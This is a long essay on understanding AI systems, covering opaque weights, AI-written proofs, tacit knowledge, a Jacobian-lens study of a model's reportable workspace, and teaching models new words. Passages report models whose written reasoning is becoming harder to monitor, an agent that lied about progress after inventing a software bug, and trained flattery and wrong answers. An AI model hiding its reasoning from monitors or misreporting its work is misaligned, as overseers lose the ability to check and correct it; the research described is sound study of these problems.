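A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, completely describe it because they determine what it computes for any input. Llama 3.1 70B has about 70 billion weights, and reading them at one a second would take more than 2,200 years. Hewitt and colleagues observe that researchers know the exact computation and still don't think they understand the network.

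Length isn't the only problem. Hewitt and colleagues doubt that even a complete map of a model's features and their functions would be enough to understand it. They point to the worm *C. elegans*, whose 302 neurons biologists have mapped in full. One person could learn the whole wiring diagram, but biologists still can't explain the worm's behaviour from it. A model's weights are more informative in one respect, because they fully specify its computation, while the diagram omits much of how the neurons affect one another.

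The philosopher Paul Humphreys introduced the term epistemic opacity for such cases. A process is opaque to a person at a given time if the person doesn't know all the elements of the process that matter for knowing about it. It is essentially opaque if the person, given their nature, couldn't know them all. Humphreys was thinking of computer simulations, which take too many steps for anyone to follow.

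Which parts of a model's computation matter depends on the question. Checking that its arithmetic was done correctly requires every step, but explaining why it refused a request might require only a few features and their effects. If understanding always required every step, even a pocket calculator would be opaque to its user, who knows nothing about the states of its circuits. So the opacity of the weights doesn't prove that nobody can understand a model, although it is often hard to know in advance which parts matter.

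Juan Manuel Durán and Nico Formanek argued in 2018 that people can be justified in trusting an opaque process if they have good evidence that it is reliable. Such evidence gives them a reason to believe the result but doesn't explain it. Mathematicians have argued about this difference for fifty years, and in 2026 it became one of the main disputes in their field.

### Proofs that nobody has read

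In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. They reduced the problem to well over a thousand arrangements of countries, which a computer took more than a thousand hours to check. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that a proof must be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through all of it. Nobody had done this for the four-colour proof. According to Tymoczko, mathematicians who accepted it were relying on something like an experiment, and had changed what they meant by "proof". Paul Teller replied that surveying a proof is only how people find out that it is a proof.

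Teller's position has become stronger since then, at least on whether such proofs are reliable. Mathematicians can now write a proof in a formal language and have a program check every step. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists the four-colour theorem among the formalised results. But a reliable check doesn't give the sense of why the theorem is true that a reader would get from a shorter proof.

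On 2 December 2026, Anthropic published a solution to the invariant subspace problem. The problem asks whether every bounded linear transformation of an infinite-dimensional space with lengths and angles (a separable complex Hilbert space) maps some smaller closed subspace, other than zero, into itself. Claude found a transformation that doesn't, so the answer is no. The paper is five pages long (Antipov, *5 страниц против столетия исследований*, 2026). According to *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026), Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the paper and improved its presentation, and its formal version passes three independent checkers. The formal version depends on 55,855 definitions, theorems and other items, so the paper is short partly because its readers already know a great many terms.

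The other result is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the points where a function tied to the prime numbers equals zero. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof written with Claude in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Its 17.4 million lines would take about 200 days to read at a line a second without sleep. Alpöge published no paper explaining it. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts its length at 60,000 pages and quotes Alpöge's guess that most of it is unnecessary. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who ran most of the checks, told NPR that nobody understands the proof. But Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) also quotes Sutherland as "more confident that this proof is correct than any proof" he had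 seen before.

AI proofs can be readable. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranks new results by how well mathematicians have digested them. The top-ranked result is about the equations of fluid flow, and three mathematicians wrote both a readable proof and a formal proof of it with heavy AI assistance.

Two months before the Riemann proof, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, warned that AI companies were pursuing the wrong goal. Their declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), calls solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a good proxy because it took new ideas, which other mathematicians then simplified over the years until students could learn them from a textbook. The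 signatories fear that the rapid production of true-or-false answers will cut this process short.

Henry Cohn (2026) explains in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* why the process can't be skipped. Even with an excellent teacher, people have to reconstruct ideas for themselves to understand them deeply. Cohn therefore calls an impenetrable solution "barely progress at all". Cohn's example is a human one, Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture in number theory. Even if the proof is valid, it has had little impact because other mathematicians haven't been able to follow it fully. With the Riemann proof mathematicians lack only understanding, but with Mochizuki's they also lacked certainty, because nobody could check it by machine.

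De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, distinguish two notions of proof. A logical proof is one that a mechanical procedure can verify, and an intelligible proof conveys ideas that mathematicians can grasp, share and build on. The two used to go together, since nobody could construct a very complicated logical proof without some grasp of why the theorem was true. De Toffoli and Duede think a real solution needs both. They add that an intelligible argument with gaps can also block progress, because it may turn out to be wrong.

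Others object to ranking understanding first. Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, explains in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026) that mathematicians range from those who solve problems in order to understand to those who seek understanding in order to solve problems. He didn't want to tell the second group that their temperament was wrong. Hales cares most about the consistency and reliability of mathematics, which formal proofs strengthen.

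Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, one of two respondents in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), argues that mathematical understanding was never complete. Mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't fully digested, and the human proof of the classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, more than any individual can fully absorb. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that each user of a theorem must understand its proof. It is a weaker defence of the Riemann proof. Specialists understood the separate parts of the classification, as Hardwig's physicists understood theirs, but nobody at first understood any large part of Alpöge's code. M. Levent Doğan, the other respondent, agrees that mathematics is about understanding but points out that universities and journals have long rewarded the number of results.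 Grant Sanderson's *If math is more than proof* (2026) suggests remedying this by giving academic credit for explanations that show how someone could have arrived at an idea.

That work has started on the Riemann proof. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has written an outline, which Novaknown summarises. The argument puts upper and lower bounds on one enormous quantity so that it cancels out, without anyone having to calculate it. The proof then repeats a construction m times. The gain grows in proportion to m and the loss in proportion to m², so repetition is worthwhile only up to about √x times, where x is the size of the numbers under study. This limit leads to the exponent of one half that the hypothesis requires. A reader of the outline can't confirm the proof, but can already answer one of Woodward's questions, since a loss that grew faster would have led to a weaker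 result. Researchers with a four-hundred-page label could start in the same way, by looking for the few conditions that explain most of the feature's responses and leaving the exceptions for a program to search.

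## Skills that cannot be told

Some of what people know seems impossible to put into words at any length. Most cyclists can't say how they stay upright, and people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd without being able to describe it to a stranger. Philosophers call this tacit knowledge. If language models have tacit knowledge, a researcher can't learn how a model does something just by asking.

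### Knowing how and knowing that

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing that something is true. A witty person knows how to make good jokes and spot bad ones, but cannot give a recipe for either. Ryle rejected the idea that acting intelligently means first consulting a rule and then following it. He argued that people can consult rules well or badly, since they may choose one that doesn't suit the occasion. If consulting a rule well required consulting another rule first, that would require a third, and so on without end, so nobody would ever act.

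If Ryle is right, a cyclist's silence is no evidence against the effability principle, because a skill is neither true nor false.

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied in *Knowing How* (2001) that know-how is a kind of knowledge of facts. Someone who knows where to buy a newspaper knows, of a particular place, that they can buy one there. Likewise, Stanley and Williamson argued, someone knows how to ride a bicycle if they know, of a particular way of riding, that it is a way for them to ride. They answered Ryle's regress by denying that people must consult a fact to use it. A person who turns a doorknob uses the knowledge that this opens the door, usually without thinking about it.

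One difficulty is that a spectator can point at Hannah, know that *that* is a way to ride a bicycle, and still be unable to ride one. Stanley and Williamson reply that Hannah grasps this fact in a practical way and the spectator does not. They compare the spectator to a man who looks in a mirror and sees somebody whose trousers are on fire, but doesn't realise that he is looking at himself. He already knows the fact that matters, but he will reach for water only once he thinks of it as a fact about himself. Critics object that this brings back Ryle's distinction under another name, because the whole difference between Hannah and the spectator now depends on this practical way of grasping the fact, which nobody has fully explained.

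The outcome of this debate matters little to someone who wants to learn the skill. Even if "This is a way for me to ride" states exactly what Hannah knows, hearing her say it would not teach anyone else to ride.

### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi summed up the problem in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) with the remark that "we can know more than we can tell". In an earlier book he had worked out a rule that cyclists follow without knowing it. A rider who starts to tip steers into a curve, and the curve that balances a given lean is

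radius = speed² ÷ (*g* × tan of the angle of lean)

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. At 5 metres per second and a lean of 5 degrees, the radius is about 29 metres. At twice the speed, it is about 117 metres. The rule is accurate, but learning it doesn't help anyone to ride.

The sociologist Harry Collins thought that Polanyi's examples ran together several reasons why people don't tell what they know. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) he separated three:

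- Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could put into words but haven't. In the 1970s Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. None succeeded from published papers alone, partly because the builders didn't realise which details mattered, such as the length of a certain wire.
- Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the human body and brain. An engineer can write balancing rules for a machine, but a person can't apply them fast enough. Collins suggested that on a small asteroid, where a bicycle would take a very long time to fall over, a rider could follow written instructions.
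- Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society. Cycling in traffic means knowing when a driver's glance is a promise to give way, and such conventions vary from place to place. Collins thought that people could only pick them up by living among others who have them, and that nobody knew how to build them into a machine.

Language models have since learned many social conventions from text. This is evidence against the strictest reading of Collins's last claim, but it doesn't show that anyone can write the conventions down as rules.

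### When experts can't explain

Chick sexing was long a favourite example of a skill that cannot be put into words. Hatcheries separate male chicks from female ones on the day they hatch, and professionals sort about a thousand an hour with over 98% accuracy. Trainees were said to need years of practice. Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar (1987) interviewed and watched a man who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years, and worked out which part of the chick to look at. They then asked novices to judge the sex of chicks in 18 photographs, including rare and difficult cases, and the novices got 60.5% right. After brief instruction on where to look and how to use whether the structure there was bulging or flat, the novices judged the same photographs in a new order and got 84% right, comparable to a sample of professionals. The correlation between the photographs' difficulty for novices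 and for professionals rose from 0.21 to 0.82.

The novices still couldn't have done the job, which involves handling a live chick and looking at it for less than half a second. But the part of the skill that had seemed most mysterious could be explained in a few sentences, so in Collins's terms it was relational.

Engineers who built expert systems in the 1970s and 1980s struggled to turn specialists' skills into rules. These programs applied hundreds of if-then rules, which the engineers got by interviewing specialists. Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of the field, described how a specialist would agree to a rule and then add that anyone who had seen enough cases would know it wasn't quite true. The engineers added exceptions until the rules were at risk of becoming thousands of special cases. Labels for features in AI models can also break up into special cases.

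Some experts also gave explanations that didn't match what they did. In 1983 Paul Johnson described a professor of medicine who taught students one method of diagnosis and used another. When Johnson pointed this out, the professor admitted not knowing how the diagnoses came about and making up plausible methods because students had to be taught something.

People can make a choice without knowing what influenced it. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) reported an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Forty percent chose the pair on the far right and only 12% chose the pair on the far left, but none mentioned position as a reason.

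### How a model says it adds

The same thing can happen in a language model. In 2025, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Some features estimated the answer at about 92. Others acted like a memorised table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The model answered 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked the model how it had reached its answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. This is probably because it learned to explain addition from people's explanations but had to find its own way of producing the answers. The professor of medicine similarly taught one method and used another in practice.

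The method is therefore tacit for the model, but it can be put into words, because the researchers described it in a few sentences. A model's wrong explanation is only weak evidence that no right one exists.

### The Jacobian lens

To find out which parts of its activations a model can talk about, researchers need a test that doesn't rely on the model's own account. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced one called the Jacobian lens. It refines the logit lens, and they built it in four steps, mainly for Claude Sonnet 4.5:

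1. They ran the model on 1,000 texts similar to those it was trained on.
2. For each layer and token, they calculated how a tiny change in the activation would alter the model's final activations, at that token and at every later one. Mathematicians call such a table of rates of change a Jacobian.
3. They averaged these tables over all the tokens and texts, which gave one table *J* per layer.
4. To read an activation *h*, they multiplied it by the table for its layer and compared the result with the vector for every token.

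The lens then ranks the tokens by

probabilities = softmax(*W* × norm(*J* × *h*))

where *W* contains the token vectors, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The logit lens is the special case in which *J* changes nothing.

Averaging over many texts separates what a model could say in many situations from what it happens to say in one. Suppose that in three texts, a small push in one direction raises the score for "spider" by 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, while a push in another direction changes the score by 0.9, −0.8 and −0.1. The averages are 0.4 and 0, so only the first direction counts as a general disposition to say "spider".

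The lens gives one direction per token at each layer. Gurnee and colleagues define an activation's J-space component as the part that a small number of these directions, usually up to 25, can reproduce. This component never accounted for more than 10% of the variance. The texts of natural language autoencoders recover most of the variance, but they describe the activation from outside and don't show what the model is ready to output.

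The J-space component is small, but it largely determines what the model reports. In one experiment, the model thought of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then named it. The researchers split the model's internal representation of a concept into the J-space component and the rest, then swapped each part for the matching part of another concept. Swapping the J-space component brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the rest, which accounted for about 93% of the variance, did so in 5%.

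The model also uses this component to reason. To finish "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it has to identify the spider, which the sentence doesn't name. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, and when the researchers replaced it with "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar swaps worked on 70% of 50 such questions. In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency together, so several parts of the model must read the same representation.

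### What survives without it

Gurnee and colleagues then removed the ten most active J-space directions at every token, across a band of layers. They spared any token the model was about to say, so that the test would affect its thinking more than its speech. The model still wrote fluently, but its abilities split into two groups:

| Little or no loss | Well below the smaller Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
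| Multiple-choice knowledge questions | Open trivia questions |
| Finding an answer in a passage | Summarising |
| Telling positive from negative text | Questions that take two steps of recall |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | Translation |
| Picking the odd one out | Analogies, simple ciphers and sonnets |

Performance on arithmetic word problems held up much better when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly, presumably because the written steps could store information that the J-space no longer held.

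The division resembles the one between practised skills and deliberate thought in people, but it is hard to state exactly. Knowledge questions can fall on either side, depending on whether the model has to choose an answer or produce one. Gurnee and colleagues admit that they can't predict whether a given task will need the J-space.

Their tests on single pieces of information are more revealing. When the model was given a passage in Spanish, its J-space contained "Spanish" whatever the task. When the researchers swapped this for "French", the model identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

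A model also has to track line length to start new lines in the right place. When it was only continuing a text, no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared and the model answered "46", or "65" after the swap. When they asked only for the first letter of the number, it answered "F", or "S" after the swap.

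This is close to Ryle's distinction between knowing how and knowing that. The model can break lines without having the count in a form it can report. It can report the count when asked, but it may do so by counting again with a different method, so the result doesn't show that it can report on the mechanism that breaks the lines.

The reportable contents of the J-space also seem to be mainly results. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 at successive layers, but not how the model added 4 and 17. This fits the earlier addition study, in which the model gave the right answer but described its method incorrectly.

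### Comparison with the human brain

The study takes its name from global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised systems at once. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists who developed the theory, discuss the findings in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, a commentary that Anthropic invited. They compare the addition study with human introspection, which often produces fictitious accounts of how people reached a decision. They think the J-space may be similarly cut off from much of the model's processing, though they add that the evidence is still thin.

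They also asked for tests used on people, and Anthropic ran some of them. In one, the model read a passage that implied France without naming it, then had to name either the implied country or a different one. Removing "France" from the early workspace layers hardly affected the model's ability to name the implied country, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to name a different one. People, too, seem to need conscious control to suppress an automatic response.

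At first the J-space seemed to hold much more than human working memory, with about 25 active tokens against three or four items. Dehaene and Naccache suspected that many of the tokens were facets of one idea. Later analysis supported them. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present at any point, and one or two at any single layer. Dehaene and Naccache also note that the brain's workspace sustains its activity through loops, whereas a transformer, the type of network behind Claude, passes each token through its layers once and can only loop by reading its own output. They add that Claude has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations. They regard the J-space as strong evidence of conscious processing in a functional sense, but Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude experiences anything.

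### Thoughts without a token

The lens outputs only single tokens. Gurnee and colleagues found that the concept of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, showed up as "prompt" and "injection", which a reader has to put together. The lens also doesn't show how concepts relate, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to several thoughts. For the feature that responds to small concessions, it might list "but", "although" and "admit", leaving the reader to guess the rest. Some readouts made no sense to the researchers, who don't know whether the cause was noise or a concept without a word.

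A vocabulary with different words can reveal different concepts. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind describes applying the lens to the Chinese model Qwen 3.6 27B. Its vocabulary has single tokens for whole Chinese phrases, including 什么意思, roughly "what meaning?". This token and three like it tended to appear on ambiguous text, such as crossword clues and lines that might be verse. They also seemed to affect the model's behaviour. Qwen normally recognised "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" as a pun, but when Nanda's team pushed its activations away from these tokens, it described the health benefits of eggs instead.

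Nanda calls the finding preliminary, and he chose the example replies by hand. He suspects that models with mostly English vocabularies have similar states, which the lens misses because English has no single token for them. English speakers can express the concept by asking "What does this mean?", but a gap in the model's vocabulary would be enough to hide it from anyone relying on the lens.

His replication also shows that much may depend on the model. The tests on several languages and on recognising typing errors worked in Qwen, but those on rhyme planning and arithmetic failed, possibly because Qwen is weaker or because of errors in the experiment. On two-step questions, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the unspoken middle step, so the result provides little evidence about reasoning.

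Gurnee and colleagues have begun to derive directions for phrases. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe J++, an improved version of the lens that sorts activations into clusters and discards those that give poor readouts. J++ finds intermediate steps more reliably, but it is still a table that turns an activation into a ranking of tokens.

The lens finds only what it can match to tokens, so the word-like concepts in the J-space don't show that the model thinks only in words. Any wordless part of the workspace would be counted as outside it. But much of what is outside the J-space seems to concern syntax and bookkeeping, such as the length of a line, which researchers can describe easily even when the model isn't ready to.

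### When models stop writing their reasoning down

To learn how a model reached an answer, researchers have mostly read the reasoning it writes before answering. That written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A step the model no longer writes down may still pass through the J-space, where the lens can detect it.

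Training can put concepts there, too. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 in the middle of tasks and trained it to write reflections based on ethical principles. They then tested it, without asking for reflections, on cases in which an AI agent had invented a software bug and had to report its progress. On a scale where 1 is an outright lie, the model's average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. When they removed the directions for 176 tokens related to ethics and reflection, the score rose to 0.22. Learning to state principles changed what the model did, although Ryle would not have expected learning to recite a maxim to make anyone act on it.

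Practice may reduce a task's dependence on the J-space. Tasks the model has done many times, such as continuing a Spanish text, no longer depend on it. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful behaviour could become just as automatic if training reinforced it often enough, and the lens might then show nothing unusual while the model carried it out.

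## Coining new words for machine concepts

The Jacobian lens can show a concept only if the model's vocabulary has a token for it. People can coin a word when they lack one, and researchers can add words to a model's vocabulary. But people may use a new word without learning much from it about the concept.

### Anything a person can think can have a name

Pruss (2025), in *The unthinkable and the ineffable*, argues that a language can express any fact that an identifiable person can think about on its own at an identifiable time. If Alice is thinking about exactly one fact, we can stipulate that the sentence "Xyzzies" expresses that fact, whatever it is.

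Pruss points out that this doesn't cover every fact. If only God can think a certain fact, and God always thinks all its consequences too, we might have no way to single out that fact and attach a word to it. Human thoughts don't seem to have this problem, because we can single them out with descriptions like "the main fact Alice was thinking about at noon". Pruss concludes that people can express anything they can think.

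Pruss's claim is weaker than the effability principle. Katz held that English already has a sentence for every thought, while Pruss claims only that we could add one. The added sentence may also convey very little. If Alice says "Xyzzies" to Bob, he learns that she is stating whatever she was thinking at noon, but not what that thought was.

Features are just as easy to name. A researcher could stipulate that a text is "plim" if feature 4,081 is active on it. Anyone with the model could then check whether "This sentence is plim" is true. The word would be exact even if no explainer could describe the feature, but people would learn no more from it than from the number 4,081.

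Pruss distinguishes two ways of extending a language. A weak extension adds words that existing words can define, as when mathematicians define "continuous" in terms of "limit". A strong extension needs something outside language, such as pointing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) gives the example of someone who looks at a bush and names the insect on a certain branch "Charlie". The branch may hold many insects, but if the speaker can see only one, the name belongs to that one. If the language had no earlier way to refer to that insect, no existing phrase could replace the name.

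A name for the concession feature would be a weak extension, because "conceding a small point in order to defend a larger one" roughly defines it. "Plim" is a strong extension, because what it applies to depends on the model. Only a strong extension can name a feature that has no usable description.

### Which machine concepts need a name

In their 2025 position paper, Hewitt and colleagues picture human concepts and machine concepts as two overlapping sets. The idea behind a move that the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 may belong only to the machine set. The move surprised top players and may have come from a general pattern that no person had thought of. Hewitt and colleagues want to coin new words to teach people such patterns and to teach machines the human concepts they lack.

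A useful name is neither too specific nor too general. Nobody has a word for the exact positions of the chairs around one table, because they could hardly ever use it again. "Thing" doesn't tell a listener much, because it applies to everything. Successful new words such as "doomscroll" and "vibe" fall between these extremes. Zaslavsky and colleagues found a similar compromise in colour vocabularies. Hewitt and colleagues add that the concept must be one the learner could master with help.

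*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that new terms are useful where existing concepts leave an important distinction unresolved. Hewitt and colleagues would mark the label of the "sentiment neuron" with a small M, for "machine". In 1976, the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that programmers misled themselves by giving parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND", as *wishful mnemonics* (2023) recounts. He advised them to use a name like "G0034" and see whether they could still convince anyone that the part understood anything.

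One objection is that the gap will close as models improve. Language models once could barely write a coherent paragraph and now write poetry and code, so the overlap has grown. Hewitt and colleagues reply that superhuman systems will probably widen the gap, because they will do things that people don't yet know how to do. That is plausible for Go, but a machine can also outperform people by combining familiar concepts faster or over more steps. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) argues that current models inherit their concepts from their training data and don't invent new ones on their own. Even so, a model could learn a distinction from human text that no writer meant to draw.

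Another objection is that we already have all the words we need. Hewitt and colleagues concede that existing words may be able to describe any concept, though the description could be long and cumbersome. They argue for new words because short names make communication easier and combine well with other words. So despite its title, *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* makes an argument about lexical gaps that is compatible with the effability principle.

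### Teaching a model a new word

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the idea on Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google. Before a model processes a token, it looks up a list of numbers for it, called the token's embedding. The researchers taught the model a new word by changing only this list:

1. They froze the model and added one token, whose embedding they copied from an unrelated word such as "accurate" or "single".
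2. They had a stronger model answer 700 questions in a particular way, for example by flattering the user as much as possible. With three samples per question, this gave 2,100 examples.
3. They added "Give me a … answer" to each question, with the new word in the gap. They then adjusted the embedding until the model preferred the flattering answers to its usual ones.
4. They asked the model what the word meant, by requesting synonyms and by putting 12 questions to it. Another model condensed its replies to the questions into one long instruction.
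5. They replaced the new word with a synonym or with the long instruction, and checked whether the model still behaved in the same way.

They scored each version by how much of the gap it closed between the model's usual answers and the training answers:

share of gap closed = (score − usual score) ÷ (training score − usual score)

For example, the model's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training answers for "single sentence" averaged 1.2. When the researchers replaced the new word with "statement", one of the model's synonyms for it, the average was 7.0. The synonym therefore closed 86% of the gap between the usual answers and the training answers, or (42.9 − 7.0) ÷ (42.9 − 1.2).

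These are the results on 100 questions that weren't in the training set:

| Behaviour | New word | Long description | First synonym | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 23% | 44% |
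| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% | 39% |

A score above 100% means the model went further than the training answers. The model could often describe what the new words meant, even though the training examples never defined them. For instance, it explained the word for wrong answers as "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt".

### What the scores say about lexical gaps

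On average, a long description worked nearly as well as the new word, and a single existing word worked much worse. This is weak evidence of lexical gaps, because English already has words for most of these behaviours. The synonyms scored low mainly because the small model that suggested them was bad at finding them. For a flattering answer, it suggested "unmatched" and "unrivaled" instead of the obvious word, "flattering".

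The starting embeddings may also have influenced the synonyms, as the new words seem to have kept some of the meaning of the original words. The word for flattery started as "single", and its synonyms included "unique" and "individual". The word for frequent use of "like" also started as "single", and its synonyms included "solitary" and "lone". The word for short answers started as "accurate" and produced "exact" and "precise".

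The long descriptions could fail for similar reasons. For frequent use of "like", the new word closed 103% of the gap and the description only 32%. Yet the concept is easy to describe, since the researchers had created the training answers with a one-line instruction to use "like" as much as possible. The model's description asked instead for a "solitary, introspective, and slightly awkward tone", along with informal fillers. In this case the failure lay with the speaker rather than the language, as Katz would have argued.

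All seven behaviours came from English instructions, so all of them could be expressed in English. The new word closest to naming a machine concept stood for answers to which a Gemini model assigns a higher probability than to a reference answer. Prompted with this word, Gemma gave such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% when prompted with five examples instead. We can describe this concept exactly in English, but, as with "plim", the description only specifies which model to check, not what the answers have in common.

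In the position paper, Hewitt and colleagues came closer to learning something from a word. They had an earlier Gemma model rate its own answers out of five, then trained a new word for "good" on its highest-rated and lowest-rated answers. When they used the new word to request "extremely good" answers, Gemma rated the results 3.8 on average, against 3.2 for "extremely not good" ones. Asked for an "extremely not good" tiramisu recipe, the model refused on safety grounds, which fits its ratings, since it often rated refusals lowest. The difference in scores is small, but people learned something from it about the model's standards and not only their own.

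A new word seems to add little where English already has a good phrase. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, taught another small model, Mistral 7B, two new words. The word for short answers closed 95.5% of the gap, and plain English instructions closed 94.8%. For answers suited to young children, the word closed 69.2% and the instructions 85.7%. When one request used both words, the child-friendly score fell to 23.4%, which is discouraging because a main reason to coin words is to combine them. However, Park and colleagues had trained the words separately, and Hewitt and colleagues found that pairs of words worked better after training on a wider range of phrasings.

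Larger models may not need a new embedding. On five of the seven behaviours, ten examples in the prompt closed 46% of the gap for Gemma but 96% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### A synonym that works only for machines

The experiments also found words that seem to mean something different to models than to people. Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for ten synonyms of the new word for single-sentence answers. It replied, wrongly, that the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", and its list included "lack". When they added "Give me a lack answer" to questions, the average length of Gemma's answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, which is 65% of the way to a single sentence. Its tiramisu recipe ended with "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." Asking for a "lack" answer also reduced the median answer from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had not been trained on the new word, from 37 sentences to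 4.

Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. Gemma doesn't shorten its answers for every odd request, since "Give me a record answer" left them at 42.8 sentences. But the researchers relied on their own judgment that "lack" was unrelated to brevity. Some people might also reply briefly if asked for "a lack answer", perhaps because they would take it to mean one that leaves things out. Both models come from Google, so the transfer doesn't show that other companies' models would respond to "lack" the same way.

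The case is still an example of a description that works for a model but not for a human reader. "Lack" partly works as a replacement for the new word, but a person who read it as a label would learn little about what the new word does.

### Using a word without understanding it

Even a perfectly reliable new word may not bring understanding. In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. His concept of the two trees was the same, yet his word "elm" referred only to elms, because other English speakers could tell them apart. Putnam called this the division of linguistic labour. People who wear gold rings need the word "gold", but they can rely on experts to test the metal. He compared words to steamships, which need a crew, rather than hammers, which one person can use.

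On this view, a researcher can use "plim" correctly without being able to recognise a plim sentence, just as Putnam could talk about elms without being able to identify one. But a metallurgist can teach other people a test for gold that they can carry out themselves, whereas the only expert on "plim" is the model, which can sort sentences but may be unable to explain how. This is a problem when researchers want the word so that they can check the model.

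According to *The Significance of the Division of Linguistic Labor*, the British philosopher Gareth Evans accepted a principle of discrimination that Putnam rejected. Roughly, the principle is that people can think about something only if they can tell it apart from other things. If Evans was right, someone who knows only that an expert somewhere can recognise elms isn't thinking about elms. In the same way, on his view, researchers could use a new word for a machine concept without any of them having the concept. If Putnam was right, they could make true statements with the word but would still need the model to classify every new case. Either way, the stipulation argument shows that a concept can have a name, but not that people can grasp it.

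### Naming something that may not be there

A name can also make people believe in a thing that doesn't exist. In *Reify This*, Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht (2026) accuse interpretability researchers of reification, or treating an abstraction as a concrete thing. They mainly compare this to intelligence testing. Early psychometricians used factor analysis, which replaces many correlated measurements with a few underlying quantities, and took the main quantity behind test scores to be intelligence itself. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould objected that the method produces such a quantity from any set of measurements. Weatherby and colleagues give oak trees, boat speeds, cat whiskers and film reviews as examples of things to measure. They consider sparse autoencoders a modern form of factor analysis and doubt that the features they produce should count as concepts.

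They also object that language models write the labels, so one doubtful abstraction is used to explain another. In one of their examples, "Homer takes us on an epic journey" had the label "numeric values and related words". This example is weak evidence about the feature, since a poor explainer can mislabel a real feature.

Interpretability researchers can reply in a way psychometricians couldn't, by changing a feature and seeing what happens. When Anthropic fixed a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at a high value, Claude described itself as the bridge. Replacing features for smallness with features for heat changed Claude's answers in three languages. These results are good evidence that these particular features affect what the model does.

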